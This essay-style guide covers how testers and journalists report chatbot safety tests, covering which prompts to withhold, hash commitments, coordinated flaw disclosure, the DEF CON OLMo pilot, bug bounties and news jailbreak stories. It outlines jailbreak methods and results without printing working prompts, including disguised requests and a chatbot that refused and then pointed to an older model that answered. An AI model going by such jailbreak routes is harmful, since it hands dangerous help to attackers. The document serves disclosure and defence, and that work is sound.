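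Even 20 labels can show that a judge is badly wrong. If it wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers, the chance of seeing no false alarms among 20 of them is less than 0.1%. A result with no false alarms is less informative, because the judge's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%.

Validating a judge would not be worth the effort for the original ExampleChat test, because two people can read all 20 answers in an evening and use their own labels for the result. The report then needs the rubric and a sentence such as "Two of us read every answer separately, agreed on 19 and counted the disputed one as not harmful."

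## Which prompts to publish and which to give only to the developer

The ExampleChat tester has 20 prompts, 20 answers, the settings, a rubric and two people's labels. If the tester publishes all of it, anyone can check the result but also copy the six prompts that worked. If the tester publishes only "6 of 20", readers can't check the number. It is better to decide separately who should see each part of the record.

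### Three audiences

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's July 2026 post for the AAIMES Network recommends as much openness as possible, with different levels of detail for three audiences. The public should get what it needs to understand the result, with minimal risk of misuse. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight organisations, can get more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need the full findings to fix the flaws. The post recommends withholding material from the public if it is dangerous in itself, if it shows how to attack a model, or if it might end up in developers' training data and spoil the test.

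The post doesn't go through a test record item by item. For a test of safeguards, a reasonable division would be:

| Part of the record | Public | Trusted body | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Mild examples, and categories for the rest | All, or a random sample | Every prompt that worked, word for word |
| Full transcripts | Redacted extracts | Those behind the main claims | Every failure, with the time of each request |
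| Settings | All, unless they contain the attack | All | All |
| Grading rubric | The criteria | The criteria and any answer key | The criteria and any answer key |
| Counts | All | All | All |

The sensitive part of a transcript depends on the test. An attacker learns nothing new from a blunt request for weapon instructions, so only the answer needs protecting. The wording of a disguised request may be more useful to an attacker than any one answer, because the attacker can reuse it. Settings are usually safe to publish, but a system prompt that the tester wrote may contain the attack. A rubric that lists the details a harmful answer should include also works as partial instructions.

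Small testers may struggle to find a trusted body. A reporter without contacts at a government institute could ask a university specialist to read the prompts and answers and confirm in print that the report describes them accurately. The division above is only a proposal, since governments have yet to settle what evaluators should and should not share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

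### Should the developer get the exact prompts?

The argument for sending the developer the exact prompts is that it can then reproduce the fault, correct it, and contest any errors in the test.

Testers who use an app or API send the developer every prompt, even if they would rather keep their prompts secret so that the developer can't train on them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark items to OpenAI's models in this way. When testers later write to the developer, they mainly reveal which conversations were tests and which prompts worked.

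Testers who can download a model's weights can keep their prompts fully secret, even from the developer, by running the model on their own hardware. For closed models, they need the developer's help. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that put Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a set of unpublished harmful prompts into a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts data in memory so that neither side can read the other's. The evaluators still had to accept some Google code that they couldn't inspect.

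OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks. A summary such as "it helped with fraud" gives engineers too little detail to reproduce the failure. Even the exact prompt may not be enough if it works only sometimes. If it works one time in ten, an engineer needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The tester should send the number of attempts and successes for each prompt, along with the model entry.

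Developers can act quickly on precise reports. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US government's AI testing centre found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports on safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to changes in the product, others to changes in policy enforcement or further training of the classifiers that detect dangerous content. Both testers were invited partners, and UK AISI met OpenAI's staff about once a week, so a tester without that relationship who emails six prompts may get a slower response.

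The developer may also block only the prompts it receives. The security company Penligent writes on its blog that OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks UK AISI had reported on GPT-5.6, but that UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. To check for this, a tester can send the developer a random half of the working prompts and retest both halves after the fix. If only the prompts the developer received stop working, the underlying weakness is probably still there.

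A drop in both halves is harder to interpret, because prompts that worked once by luck may fail on a second try even if nothing was fixed. To get a fair baseline, the tester needs to send each prompt several times before contacting the developer. Holding prompts back also leaves real safety gaps unfixed. When the answers are dangerous, or the set is as small as six prompts, it is better to give the developer every prompt and retest with new wordings, which it won't have seen in its logs.

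A developer that has the prompts and settings may notice that a request was harmless, that the grader misread an answer, or that the "instructions" wouldn't work. If it disputes the results, it has to say what is wrong with the prompts or settings. Without these details, it can only make general complaints. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* reports that, in their copyright dispute, OpenAI accused the newspaper of using "intentionally manipulated prompts", cherry-picking examples and not disclosing its parameters. The Times replied that the opening words or sentences of its articles were enough to draw out the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

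This premise requires more disclosure than the other two. The developer can reproduce and correct the failures with only the prompts that caused them, but to contest the failure rate it also needs the prompts the chatbot refused, because a badly skewed set can still contain six genuine failures. A tester who wants to reuse the refused prompts could have a trusted body check them instead of giving them to the developer.

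Testers may worry that the developer will keep asking for more time. *Whisper Leak* (2025) examined a security flaw affecting many AI services. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025 and held publication until November. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had added defences, other providers had declined to, and several had not responded despite repeated follow-ups. If the researchers had waited for every provider, they might never have published.

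A launch-week tester can avoid most of this problem by publishing the findings without the working prompts. Counts and categories rarely help an attacker, so the tester can publish them within days. The tester should state the publication date in the first message to the developer, without asking for permission.

**Terms of service.** The developer could also use the report as evidence that the tester broke its terms. Reuters' *OpenAI says New York Times 'hacked' ChatGPT to build copyright lawsuit* (2024) reports that, in the same copyright case, OpenAI told a court the Times had used "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use". Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking anti-hacking laws. The Times was suing OpenAI, so the case is weak evidence of how a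 developer would treat someone who reports a flaw in good faith, but it does show that a developer can invoke its terms in a dispute.

Testers can also lose their accounts because of the testing. OpenAI switched off account bans for UK AISI, which ordinary testers can't expect. Late in that project, finding a universal attack triggered so many moderation flags that an ordinary user would probably have been banned. Testers should therefore finish collecting and saving their evidence before they write to the developer. Safe-harbor proposals would reduce the legal risk, but until developers adopt them, a tester with reason to worry could report through a lawyer or another organisation.

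The sensible default is to send the developer every prompt that worked, with a publication date already fixed.

### What to publish instead of the prompts

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) calls results on a private benchmark "information-free in a vacuum". That is a fair description of "6 of 20" with nothing else beside it. The Canadian post suggests sharing metadata, an account of how the evaluators built and validated the set, and possibly synthetic examples. For ExampleChat, a short paragraph would do:

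> Six prompts asked for help with fraud (3 harmful answers), five with weapons (1 harmful answer), five with self-harm (no harmful answers) and four with malicious software (2 harmful answers). We wrote all 20 before the launch, tried none of them on any chatbot first, and dropped none. All were direct requests with no disguise.

The sentence about earlier trials matters most when a report compares models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This makes those five look worse than any later model. Similarly, prompts that a tester refined on one chatbot will make that chatbot look worse than its rivals.

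A redacted sample should show the kind of request and how specific the answer was, without the quantities, names, steps or any wording that got past the refusals. NBC News, for instance, withheld the prompt that worked in its tests. If too little remains after redaction, the tester can write an example and label it as synthetic.

Testers can publish some prompts later. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes keeping exam tasks secret until scoring and then publishing them with the harness, so that others can reproduce and criticise the results. This suits prompts that the tester withheld only to keep them out of training data. A prompt that draws out dangerous answers should stay private as long as it works on any widely used model.

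### What a hash proves

A tester who withholds the prompts can still show that they didn't change the prompts or the scoring rule after seeing the results. Before the test, they save both in one file and publish its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character string from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to make a second file that matches. Anyone who later receives the file can compute the hash again and compare it with the published one.

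Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties it needs: hiding, meaning the published string reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning the tester can't later produce different contents for the same string. A plain hash of a short prompt hides it badly, because anyone can hash likely prompts until one matches. Adding random characters, called a salt, to the prompt before hashing prevents this.

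Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, used this method for forecasts about medical research. In the later forecasts, each item on a list got its own hash:

*c*ᵢ = SHA-256(*s*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the item, *s*ᵢ is a random 16-byte salt, and the bar joins the two end to end. A tester who does this can reveal a single prompt with its salt and keep the others secret. Gracia also anchored the record in the Bitcoin blockchain so others can check its date.

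The hash proves that the file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the prompts are good or that the tester hadn't tried them before sealing the file. The tester could also seal several lists and open only the most damaging one. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to each request three times in ten, and a tester seals ten lists of 20 different requests, there is about a 70% chance that at least one list will produce 9 or more harmful answers (45%). Gracia deals with this by declaring every list that was sealed and then withdrawn.

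The hash also doesn't show that the tester sent the prompts in the file. Rajore and colleagues warn that the owner of a private test could show auditors a good set of prompts and use a poor one in the evaluation. Their cryptographic remedy needs the developer's participation. Saved API logs offer some evidence of what an outside tester sent, and the developer can search its own records, if it has kept them, for the prompts.

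A trusted body can check the quality of a large sealed set by opening a random sample, as long as it chooses the sample after the tester has published the hashes. If a share *q* of the prompts are sound, the chance that all *k* prompts in the sample pass is roughly *q*^*k*. In an example from Rajore and colleagues, 100 prompts sampled from a set that is 95% sound would all pass only about 0.6% of the time. With a sample of 20, all the prompts would pass 36% of the time if the set were 95% sound, and about 1% of the time if it were 80% sound. For the ExampleChat test, the trusted body can read all 20 prompts.

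### The record of contact

Readers also need to know what the developer knew and when. Suppose the ExampleChat tester sent each of the six working prompts ten more times before contacting the developer, and got 41 harmful answers out of 60. The record could then look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What we sent | The 6 prompts and answers, success counts, model entry and rubric |
| When | 15 May 2026, 09:00 UTC, to the developer's security address |
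| Time before publication | Six days; our first message gave the date of 21 May |
| Reply | 16 May: confirmed receipt. 19 May: said it had fixed the problem, and disputed one answer as public information |
| Retest | 20 May, same settings. Same 6 prompts, ten times each: 3 of 60 harmful. Six new wordings, ten times each: 24 of 60 harmful |

The tester could then report that the developer had largely blocked the prompts it received, but that similar requests still worked. Without the last row, readers would have to rely on the developer's claim that it had fixed the problem.

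Testers can't always retest a fix. After UK AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration issue kept the institute from verifying how effective the final version was, according to The Decoder. In such cases, the tester should write "the developer reports a fix, which we could not test".

If the developer doesn't answer, "no reply by 21 May" is more accurate than "declined to comment". A tester who never contacted the developer should say so and explain why. *ADVERSA* (2026), which tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, states that its author notified no vendor because the methods were widely known. It also says which prompts the author withheld and that researchers can request them. The disclosure is clear, but the reason is weaker than it looks, because a well-known method can still work and the developer could have used the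 exact wording to find out why.

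## Coordinated flaw disclosure, from the 2024 proposal to shared reporting forms

A tester who decides to contact the developer has to work out whom to write to, how long to wait, and what to do if the developer says there is no flaw. Software security has had standard answers to these questions for decades. Since 2024, researchers have tried to adapt those answers to AI by proposing a process, trying it out at a hacker conference, and then building a shared reporting form.

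### How disclosure works in software

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, took coordinated vulnerability disclosure as their model. It usually goes like this:

1. A researcher finds a vulnerability and reports it privately to the vendor.
2. The vendor checks the report and works on a fix. The researcher keeps the details private in the meantime, often for up to 90 days.
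3. The vendor releases the fix, and the researcher publishes the finding.
4. The vulnerability gets an entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to it by the same number. Related databases record the affected products, the type of weakness and a severity score.

If the vendor rejects the report, the researcher can go public or, in some cases, appeal to MITRE, the US non-profit that manages the catalogue. Following the process also helps researchers show that they acted in good faith, which makes a legal dispute less likely.

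### Why AI models are a poor fit

AI models make mistakes even when they work as intended. Users expect a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use to the vendor. Even thousands of such reports may call only for new training data. An easy way to get past the filter is much more serious, because the vendor may have to change how it operates. Some failures are unacceptable even once. Cattell and colleagues think somebody has to judge case by case where a failure falls between these extremes.

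A flaw may also be visible only in statistics. If a reporter collects only cases of women whom a hiring model rejected, the report can look damning even if the model is unbiased. The vendor can also dismiss a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody outside the company can check.

Hidden versions and silent updates also make faults harder to prove. Outside researchers can keep an old version of installed software and demonstrate a fault after the vendor has fixed it. They can't do this with a hosted model, so once the developer changes the model and the fault disappears, they can no longer prove that it existed.

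The CVE definition of a vulnerability is also too narrow, because it covers only weaknesses that attackers can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Dangerous dieting advice from a chatbot to a teenager would probably not count.

Some security specialists see less need for a separate process. At the October 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI describes, Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, argued that finding AI vulnerabilities is very similar to finding software ones. Lauren McIlvenny, of the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University, said that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. That is a good reason to keep using the existing process for the software around a model, but that process doesn't help much with the typical launch-week finding that the model sometimes answers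 a request it should have refused.

### What the 2024 proposal would change

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. The vendor therefore has to write down both, and Cattell and colleagues propose extending the model card to include them. The intent section would contain a mission statement and measurable promises, for example that a malware detector will wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless files and miss 10% of malicious ones. The scope section would list known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix in the next year. The card would describe the whole system, including its filters, because a filter may block hate speech that the model alone would produce.

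A measurable promise would make the ExampleChat result easier to interpret. Suppose ExampleChat's card included a promise to refuse at least 95% of direct requests for help with fraud. Six of the tester's 20 requests asked for help with fraud, and three of those six got harmful answers. If the requests were typical and independent, a chatbot that refused exactly 95% of such requests would give three or more harmful answers only about 0.2% of the time. Without the promise, the tester has no agreed standard to compare the three harmful answers with.

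The weakness of this process is that the vendor decides what to promise, so it could reduce its number of official flaws by promising less. Cattell and colleagues note that Meta's model card for Llama 2 was extensive, while Mistral's model card for a base model was too sparse for the process to work.

As a partial remedy, the 2024 proposal widens the scope to match how people use a model. If enough people use a general-purpose model for something, such as medical questions, that use comes into scope even if the vendor never mentioned it. The vendor would review common uses every three or six months. The threshold is still a placeholder ("X% of users or Y number of deployments"), and outsiders would have trouble checking whether a use had reached it because the vendor holds the usage data.

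The reporter would submit a set of prompts and outputs and explain how they contradict the card. The vendor would check whether the samples support the claim and whether the behaviour violates the card. It could ask for more data or reject the report, and the reporter could then appeal to an independent panel. If the vendor claimed that the samples were biased, the panel could ask for the vendor's own data and review it without showing it to the reporter. The panel could also decide that a problem outside the card's scope was harmful enough to make public. Cattell and colleagues expect vendors and reporters to settle most cases without the panel.

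The last part is automated verification, in which software would rerun the submitted prompts to confirm the flaw, store them, and try them again on later versions in case the flaw came back. This would preserve evidence an outsider would otherwise lose, but only if the reporter submitted the prompts before the model changed. The software would also need to run each prompt several times.

### What happened at the pilot

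The pilot took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with a safety filter called WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants filed 200 flaw reports in two days. The organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

| Part of the proposal | At the pilot |
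|---|---|
| Extended model card | The card combined benchmark results with a statement of intent, and its claims were deliberately too ambitious |
| Scope that widens with common use | The card covered all common uses from the start, and the judges narrowed it |
| Independent panel | The vendor's representatives decided, with volunteers helping participants make their case |
| Automated verification | Software logged every prompt and answer, but people judged the reports |

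The pilot was a poor test of the independent panel. Cattell and colleagues had announced that independent experts would mediate disputes, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later reported that an independent panel had done so. But McGregor and colleagues, who helped run the event, describe a panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. Their account is more detailed and seems more reliable on this point. It is still unknown whether a vendor would accept an outsider's ruling against it.

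The judges sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic flaw. On the first day, the judges added a $50 reward for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. By the end of the day, they had stopped paying the $50 for single jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them. One security engineer who relied heavily on jailbreaks had benefited from the $50 reward and was frustrated by the change. He went on to build systematic demonstrations and earned $2,350 in total.

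By this standard, all six harmful answers in the full ExampleChat test (three on fraud, one on weapons and two on malicious software) are individual failures. To show a systematic flaw, the tester might send 50 fraud requests, chosen by a stated rule, and report how many got harmful answers. A single failure can still matter if the answer is dangerous enough, so a developer that applied the pilot's rules too strictly would miss some serious reports.

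The complete log meant that participants couldn't hide failed attempts. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. The judges also wished participants could have labeled each answer as safe or unsafe in the software. McGregor and colleagues call this the most powerful improvement they could make. They also found the automatic scoring tools more confusing than useful.

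Processing the reports also revealed a problem with the filter. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. This setting was more permissive than the vendor's team had expected, and it made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see the setting, so they couldn't tell whether they had found a flaw in the model or in its connection to the filter.

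Another participant, a policy researcher, got OLMo to give legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges then changed the model card to say that OLMo was not for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this substantially reduces the chance of harm from responsible users. That seems optimistic, because many people who use a chatbot never read its model card. A vendor can also resolve a flaw this way without changing the model's behaviour, though McGregor and colleagues do suggest that a vendor who excludes a use should also tune the model to refuse it.

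### The 2025 proposals

The pilot involved only one vendor, but a jailbreak that works on one chatbot may also work on its competitors. When it does, the tester has to find and contact each company.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) proposes a response that draws on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025). Testers would use a standard flaw report, so that every developer received the same information. Rules of engagement would define what testers may do, and a legal safe harbor would protect those who followed the rules in good faith. A coordination centre would then pass each report to everyone who needed it.

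The centre would route reports by tags. Meta could subscribe to the tag "Llama 3.3" and receive every report about that model, while a government agency could subscribe to reports with cybersecurity impacts. A company that built its product on Llama could presumably subscribe too, which would help determine whom to tell when a flaw affects many products.

Tags don't guarantee that anyone will act on a report, and a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Majumdar and colleagues also acknowledge that cybersecurity practices may not work well for systems that behave probabilistically. Their recommendation is a page of design principles and includes no evidence from a working centre.

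### FLARE-AI's survey of reporting systems

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the standard report form and the system for routing reports. Before designing the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems from developers, security organisations and AI incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations.

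The forms collected very different amounts of information. OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE's ATLAS, a project on attacks against AI, had 53. Only the forms from Google and CERT included a question about disclosure plans, although recipients said they needed to know if a flaw was already public or about to be. On the other forms, a newspaper reporting a flaw would have to put its publication date in the description.

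The survey covers well-known systems, not a random sample. Longpre and colleagues checked the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since. One of the 12, from the OECD, was a framework that some governments used internally, not a form the public could submit.

They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People reporting flaws wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to sort and reproduce the flaws. Developers said they needed the model's version, the access route and the user's location as well as the model name. Security researchers asked for an "unknown" option for details such as the exact system. The list of organisations includes universities, bug-bounty companies and policy groups, but no news outlet.

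### How the FLARE-AI form works

The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone exploit it with bad intent, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the last answer is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

The other two answers determine which fields appear. For the ExampleChat fraud prompts, the tester would answer that no harm was known but that someone could exploit the flaw, so the report would probably be classed as a vulnerability report. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce the flaw, the session identifier, statistical evidence and the plan for public disclosure. Reporters rate the severity for individuals and for society separately, because a problem that is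 minor for one user can be serious when it affects millions.

The reporter can download the report as a machine-readable file without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's servers. They can also choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and FLARE-AI sends the report through an API or to an official email address. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, so a report that names a model goes to that model's developer unless the reporter objects.

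FLARE-AI defines a flaw more broadly than the 2024 proposal did, because the policy that the behaviour violates can be implicit. A tester could report dangerous advice from ExampleChat even if its developer had published no promises. But FLARE-AI only delivers reports, so there is no panel to hear an appeal if the developer replies that the behaviour is acceptable.

It is less clear who has agreed to receive the reports. Longpre and colleagues name CERT, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as collaborators, and say that several have committed to integrate with the routing system. Helping to design a form is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to process the reports submitted through it. A tester can email a company's official address without the company's agreement, and so should wait for a reply before writing that the developer "accepted"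 the report.

There is little evidence so far that the form improves reporting. In trial sessions, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws, and their complaints led to changes such as clearer terms and descriptions for uploaded files. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and response times to future research.

### What developers accept today

A well-designed form won't help if the developer considers the flaw out of scope. OpenAI has a public Safety Bug Bounty, separate from its security programme. The safety bounty's categories include leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and failures of account controls, according to SecurityBrief UK. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* also lists harmful actions by AI agents (products that act on a user's behalf).

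Ordinary jailbreaks mostly don't qualify for OpenAI's program. The company excludes ways around its content rules that have no "demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as getting the model to be rude or to repeat information easily found with a search engine. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes the company more bluntly as saying that "jailbreaks are out of scope for this program". A tester who wants an exception should explain what a user could do with the answer and show that it isn't readily available elsewhere.

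OpenAI's top reward is $7,500 for serious problems that a tester can reproduce consistently, according to the news aggregator Briefly. Another aggregator, Particle News, reports that attacks on agents must work about half the time. Both figures need to be confirmed against OpenAI's own rules. If the second is right, an attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though a persistent attacker could easily repeat it.

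For biological risks, OpenAI pays more but controls access. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the programme's chemical and biological questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. Participants needed an invitation or a successful application, and a non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Testing began on 16 September, almost six weeks after GPT-5's launch. In 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty's successor into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward to $50,000.

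Other developers also separate security flaws from harmful answers. According to Longpre and colleagues, Anthropic takes security reports through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, but only invited researchers can join its bounty for model safety. Google's AI programme covers three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends content violations to other channels. Longpre and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Piao, Li and Woods, which found that many AI vendors had no clearly defined disclosure channel.

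OpenAI also has a general form for reporting content, which is probably the most obvious place to report an ordinary harmful answer. According to the FLARE-AI survey, the form didn't allow anonymous reports and had no route to public disclosure or to other affected companies, so a tester would have to arrange those separately.

### Safe harbor commitments

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. For AI safety research, it would need to cover account bans as well as lawsuits. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies discourage this research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

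Most existing promises to protect outside testers are about security. IBM (2025) protects people who access a computer "solely" to test or investigate a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith, and who use the results primarily to promote security or safety. OpenAI invites good-faith hackers to report vulnerabilities and security flaws. It is unclear whether either company would treat harmful advice from a chatbot as a security flaw. At the Stanford workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council saw the same gap in the law and said legal protections should explicitly cover research on bias, toxicity and other harmful outputs.

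HackerOne (2026) made the broadest recent offer in January, when it announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for organisations to adopt. CyberScoop reports that it covers AI safety and unintended behaviour. The terms build partly on a US Justice Department policy of not seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But HackerOne can't waive another company's right to sue or close an account, so testers are protected only if the developer has adopted the terms. Testers should save a copy of the developer's policy before they start.

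### Whether a journalist is covered

A journalist can report a safety flaw, but none of these bounties or safe harbors clearly covers the work. Eligibility seems to depend more on what a person finds than on their profession. A reporter who found a security hole might well qualify for a security bounty, while a professional researcher with a handful of harmful answers might not. The confidentiality terms are a bigger problem for journalists, because they need to publish. The terms of the GPT-5 biology bounty would have required a reporter to give up control of the story before starting the test.

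Suppose the ExampleChat tester is a reporter, and the developer has a public bounty like OpenAI's. The three fraud answers might qualify as an exception if they gave a criminal practical help that a search wouldn't. The reporter could submit them, but should read the disclosure rules first, since accepting the terms might delay the story. The reporter could avoid those rules by sending the same evidence to the developer's security address, with a FLARE-AI file attached and the publication date in the first line. This would probably earn no reward, and the reporter would still be relying on the developer's goodwill to keep the account open.

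## How journalists report their tests

A news story about a chatbot test has to fit in the result, an expert's opinion and the company's reply, so reporters and editors leave things out. What they leave out affects which of the story's claims a reader can rely on.

### One jailbreak, five OpenAI models

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025) tested one jailbreak on five OpenAI models. Reporters asked an innocuous question, added the jailbreak prompt, and then asked something the model would normally refuse to answer, such as how to make a poison or defraud a bank.

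| Model | How the public could reach it | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's flagship model | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT's fallback after a user reaches a message limit | 49% |
| o4-mini | An older model still available in ChatGPT | 93% |
| oss-20b and oss-120b | Free to download | 243 of 250 (97.2%) |

The second column is one of the story's best features, because a reader who saw only GPT-5's 20 refusals wouldn't know that free users dropped to GPT-5-mini after 10 messages in five hours. The reporters also described the jailbreak in enough detail for readers to understand it, but not enough to copy it.

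The journalists didn't give the number of attempts behind the 49% and the 93%. If they rounded to the nearest whole percent, the 49% requires at least 35 attempts (17 successes) and the 93% at least 14 (13 successes). The 95% confidence interval around 49% would run from about 33% to 64% with 35 attempts, and from about 43% to 55% with 250.

This gap doesn't affect the story's most useful comparison, between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. If the jailbreak worked equally often on both models, the chance of GPT-5 refusing 20 times in a row would be about one in 700,000 (0.51^20). Even if the jailbreak's true success rate on GPT-5-mini were only 33%, the chance would be about one in 3,000. So GPT-5 almost certainly resisted this jailbreak better, provided that both models got similar questions and the answers were independent. GPT-5's failure rate could still be as high as 14%, the upper bound for 20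 refusals in a row.

The count of 243 out of 250 is more precise, but it combines two models. If each model answered 125 requests, all seven failures could have come from one model, making the success rates 94% and 100%. Readers also don't know how many different questions the 250 attempts included, so they can't tell how well the result applies to harmful requests in general.

More seriously, NBC News didn't explain what counted as a success. For the two open models, the reporters counted "clear instructions", but for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini they wrote only that the jailbreak had "tricked" the model. A vague outline might count as tricking the model without giving clear instructions. The headline is about weapons, but the questions also covered bank fraud, and readers can't tell how many of the successes involved weapons.

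Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read 10 of the answers about biological weapons. She found that individual steps often looked correct but seemed to come from different sources and would be unlikely to work together. The reporters deserve credit for including her finding, because it makes their headline less alarming. But all 10 answers came from oss-120b, so her review is weak evidence of how dangerous the answers from ChatGPT's own models were.

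The story also leaves out the sampling settings, the test dates and whether the reporters used the ChatGPT app or the API. They may have used the API, since free users could reach GPT-5-mini in the app only after using up their message limit. The difference matters because the headline is about ChatGPT's safety systems, and an API test may bypass some of them. OpenAI made this objection to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's GPT-5 comparison in the same month.

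NBC News also tried the jailbreak on the current versions of Grok, Llama, Gemini and Claude, and all four refused to help. The reporters didn't give the version names, the number of attempts or the source of the jailbreak. If they had developed it on OpenAI's models, its failure elsewhere would be weak evidence that the other companies' models were safer.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238* later described the jailbreak in NBC News's test as "publicly documented". NBC News had written only that thousands of jailbreaks were publicly documented, without saying that its own was one of them. The database's summary also says the findings prompted OpenAI to commit to further measures, but in the NBC News story a spokesperson said only that the company was constantly refining its models. Researchers who rely on the database could repeat both claims as facts about the test.

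The reporters handled disclosure fairly well. They sent their findings to OpenAI after it invited vulnerability reports in August. They withheld the prompt because OpenAI didn't appear to have fixed the problem in several models. They didn't say when they sent the findings, so OpenAI might have had a few days or almost two months to respond.

### Transcripts without a failure rate

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) draws most of its evidence from more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists shared with the newspaper. Readers need to know which model answered, how the scientist got the answer and who judged it dangerous. The article doesn't need a count of attempts or a confidence interval, because it makes no claim about how often chatbots fail.

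The paper names products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but not their versions. Google replied that some of the chats came from an earlier Gemini model and that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" questions. Without version names, readers can't check either statement. In the story's opening case, the microbiologist David Relman couldn't name the product because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. He had tested it before its release at the company's request, so this wasn't an outside test, but a reader could easily take it as evidence about a chatbot now on sale.

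The paper does better at reporting how the scientists got their answers. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist. When he asked ChatGPT about dropping material from weather balloons, it repeatedly warned him and refused to model the spread of biological material, but then modelled the spread of pollen over a city. If the paper had printed only the final answer, readers wouldn't have known about the warnings and the refusal.

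Seven experts in virology and biosecurity read the transcripts. One called some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said the chats lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. The paper doesn't report how many of the seven experts considered each transcript dangerous. That count would have helped readers weigh the companies' reply without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

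The reporters also ran their own tests. A standard jailbreak got ChatGPT to discuss details of a lethal virus. When they asked Claude about a microbe that attacks crops, it refused and suggested switching to an older model, which described the conditions the microbe needs to destroy thousands of acres. Anthropic said the switch was intentional because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. The small Claude test is useful because it shows what an ordinary user would see after a refusal, which a count of refusals would miss.

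The newspaper discloses interests unusually well. It states that it is suing OpenAI and that Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. Staufer and colleagues found that even formal evaluation reports rarely include this kind of information.

### Real conversations and other people's tests

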